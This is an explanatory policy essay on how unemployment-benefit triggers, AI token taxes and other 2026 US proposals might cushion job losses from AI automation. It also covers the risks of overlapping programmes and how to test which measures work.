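Senator Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a draft released in October 2026, would use unemployment as the indicator. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that benefits would last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so over 7 million more people would have to be unemployed to reach that level. AI could do great damage before then, especially if some displaced workers gave up looking for work, since the unemployment rate would not count them.

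A trigger based on the change in unemployment would react sooner to a recession but could miss a slow rise. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger that fires when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment could climb from 4 to 6 per cent over five years, at 0.4 points a year, without setting it off. Sensitive triggers also give false alarms. Sahm's fired in mid-2024, and no recession followed.

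To address slow erosion, a government could add a trigger based on long-term unemployment or on the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work, measured against its level several years earlier. This trigger would also respond to causes other than AI, but that hardly matters for income support, because people need the money whether they lost their jobs to software or to high interest rates.

The size of the payment matters as much as the timing. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require states to replace at least 75 per cent of a worker's earnings, up to a weekly limit of no less than two-thirds of the state's average wage. If the average wage were $1,500 a week and the state set its limit at $1,000, someone who earned $1,000 a week would get $750. The product manager in Citrini's scenario, who earned about $3,460 a week, would get $1,000, or 29 per cent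 of her old pay. That would protect most of the lower earner's spending, but the manager might still be unable to pay her mortgage, and the credit loop depends partly on high earners like her. Fully protecting them would be expensive and hard to defend politically, so giving them more time to pay their mortgages may be better.

### What lawmakers had proposed by late 2026

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representative Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026, also includes a trigger for raising a tax on large AI companies. The companies would pay tax on either the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that AI models process) or their AI revenue, whichever raised more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives starting rates of 2 and 3 per cent, which would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. The money would fund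 new jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

At its starting rates, this tax would raise money but hardly slow automation. In the layoff-trap example, AI costs 0.30 per task, and the right tax would double that price. A 3 per cent tax would reduce automation only from 65 to about 64 per cent, even if AI companies passed all of it on to their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning roughly $105 billion a year worldwide, and 3 per cent of that is about $3.2 billion. That would pay for about 53,000 jobs at $60,000 each, while a one-point rise in unemployment adds about 1.7 million unemployed people. The tax would also work poorly in an AI crash, because its rate would rise with unemployment while the revenue being taxed fell.

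A tax on tokens applies equally whether a nurse uses AI to check a dose or a company uses it to replace nurses. The bill tries to separate these uses for open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys one would pay only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would therefore still have to decide what counts as automation.

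Other plans aim at different links. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes proposals ranging from token taxes to a tax on the energy that data centres use. These are the main US bills and proposals:

| Proposal | Link it would weaken | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and higher unemployment benefits, with transition wages during retraining (Wyden) | From lost jobs to lost spending and missed loan payments | Draft, October 2026 |
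| Token or revenue tax that pays for public jobs (Casar) | From lost jobs to lost income | Introduced August 2026 |
| Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits (Kelly) | From lower wages to lower public revenue | Introduced September 2026 |
| Data-centre tax and fewer tax breaks (Wyden) | From lower wages to lower public revenue | Draft, October 2026 |
| Public fund paid in AI companies' shares (Sanders) | From lower wages to lower public revenue | Proposed in 2026 |
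| Tax credit of up to $2,500 per employee for AI training (Gottheimer and Lawler) | From lost jobs to long unemployment | Proposed |
| Reports of AI-related layoffs (Warner and Hawley) | None directly, but earlier warning | Introduced 2025 |

Most of these proposals deal with income or public revenue. The training credit covers skills such as writing prompts for AI, but doesn't help employers keep people who can check AI's work without using AI. None of the seven proposals would impose a charge for each automated task or temporarily pay firms that keep their teams.

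Some of the measures would also interfere with one another. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) says the data-centre package would remove several tax breaks for construction and add a new tax to fund help for workers. That could slow automation and pay for benefits, but it could also reduce the investment that was supporting demand in 2026. Lower investment would be harmless or even useful in an overheated economy, but much less welcome in a slump.

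The bills had little chance under the old Congress. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, summarising a New York Times report, says even the bipartisan bill on reporting layoffs had stalled, as most Republicans followed President Trump's hands-off approach to AI. According to NewsBreak's *Sen. Wyden, top Dems in Congress say more time needed*, Democrats take control in January 2027 and Wyden will become a committee chairman. He can then give his bill a hearing, but the president can still veto it.

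Meanwhile the administration was moving in the other direction on unemployment benefits. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* reports a plan to require at least five job-search activities a week, when many states require two or three. The Labor Department argues that this would keep claimants closer to the labour market. The rule might help where suitable jobs are plentiful. In a town where AI has replaced much of the office work, people could mostly lose benefits because they can't find enough places to apply.

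### Too many measures at once

A government that acts on several loops at once can easily do too much. Suppose households lose 10 billion euros a month, and three ministries each design a programme to replace 5 billion. If all three succeed, households receive 15 billion. The government can avoid this by setting one target for household income and counting every programme towards it. It should also expect programmes to take effect at different times. Benefits can rise within weeks, while a housing project may not start hiring until the slump has ended.

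It's also hard to tell which measure worked. The 2020 loans to small US firms arrived alongside extra benefits, direct payments and the Fed's purchases, so the recovery alone is weak evidence of what the loans did. To isolate their effect, economists led by David Autor compared firms just below and just above the programme's size limit. They estimated that only about a quarter to a third of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

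A slow crisis gives governments more time to build in such comparisons. They could start income support everywhere, because people can't wait for it, and introduce wage subsidies for full teams in some randomly chosen towns a year before the others. If shops and lenders did no better in the towns with the subsidy, governments could drop it and spend the money on a measure that worked.
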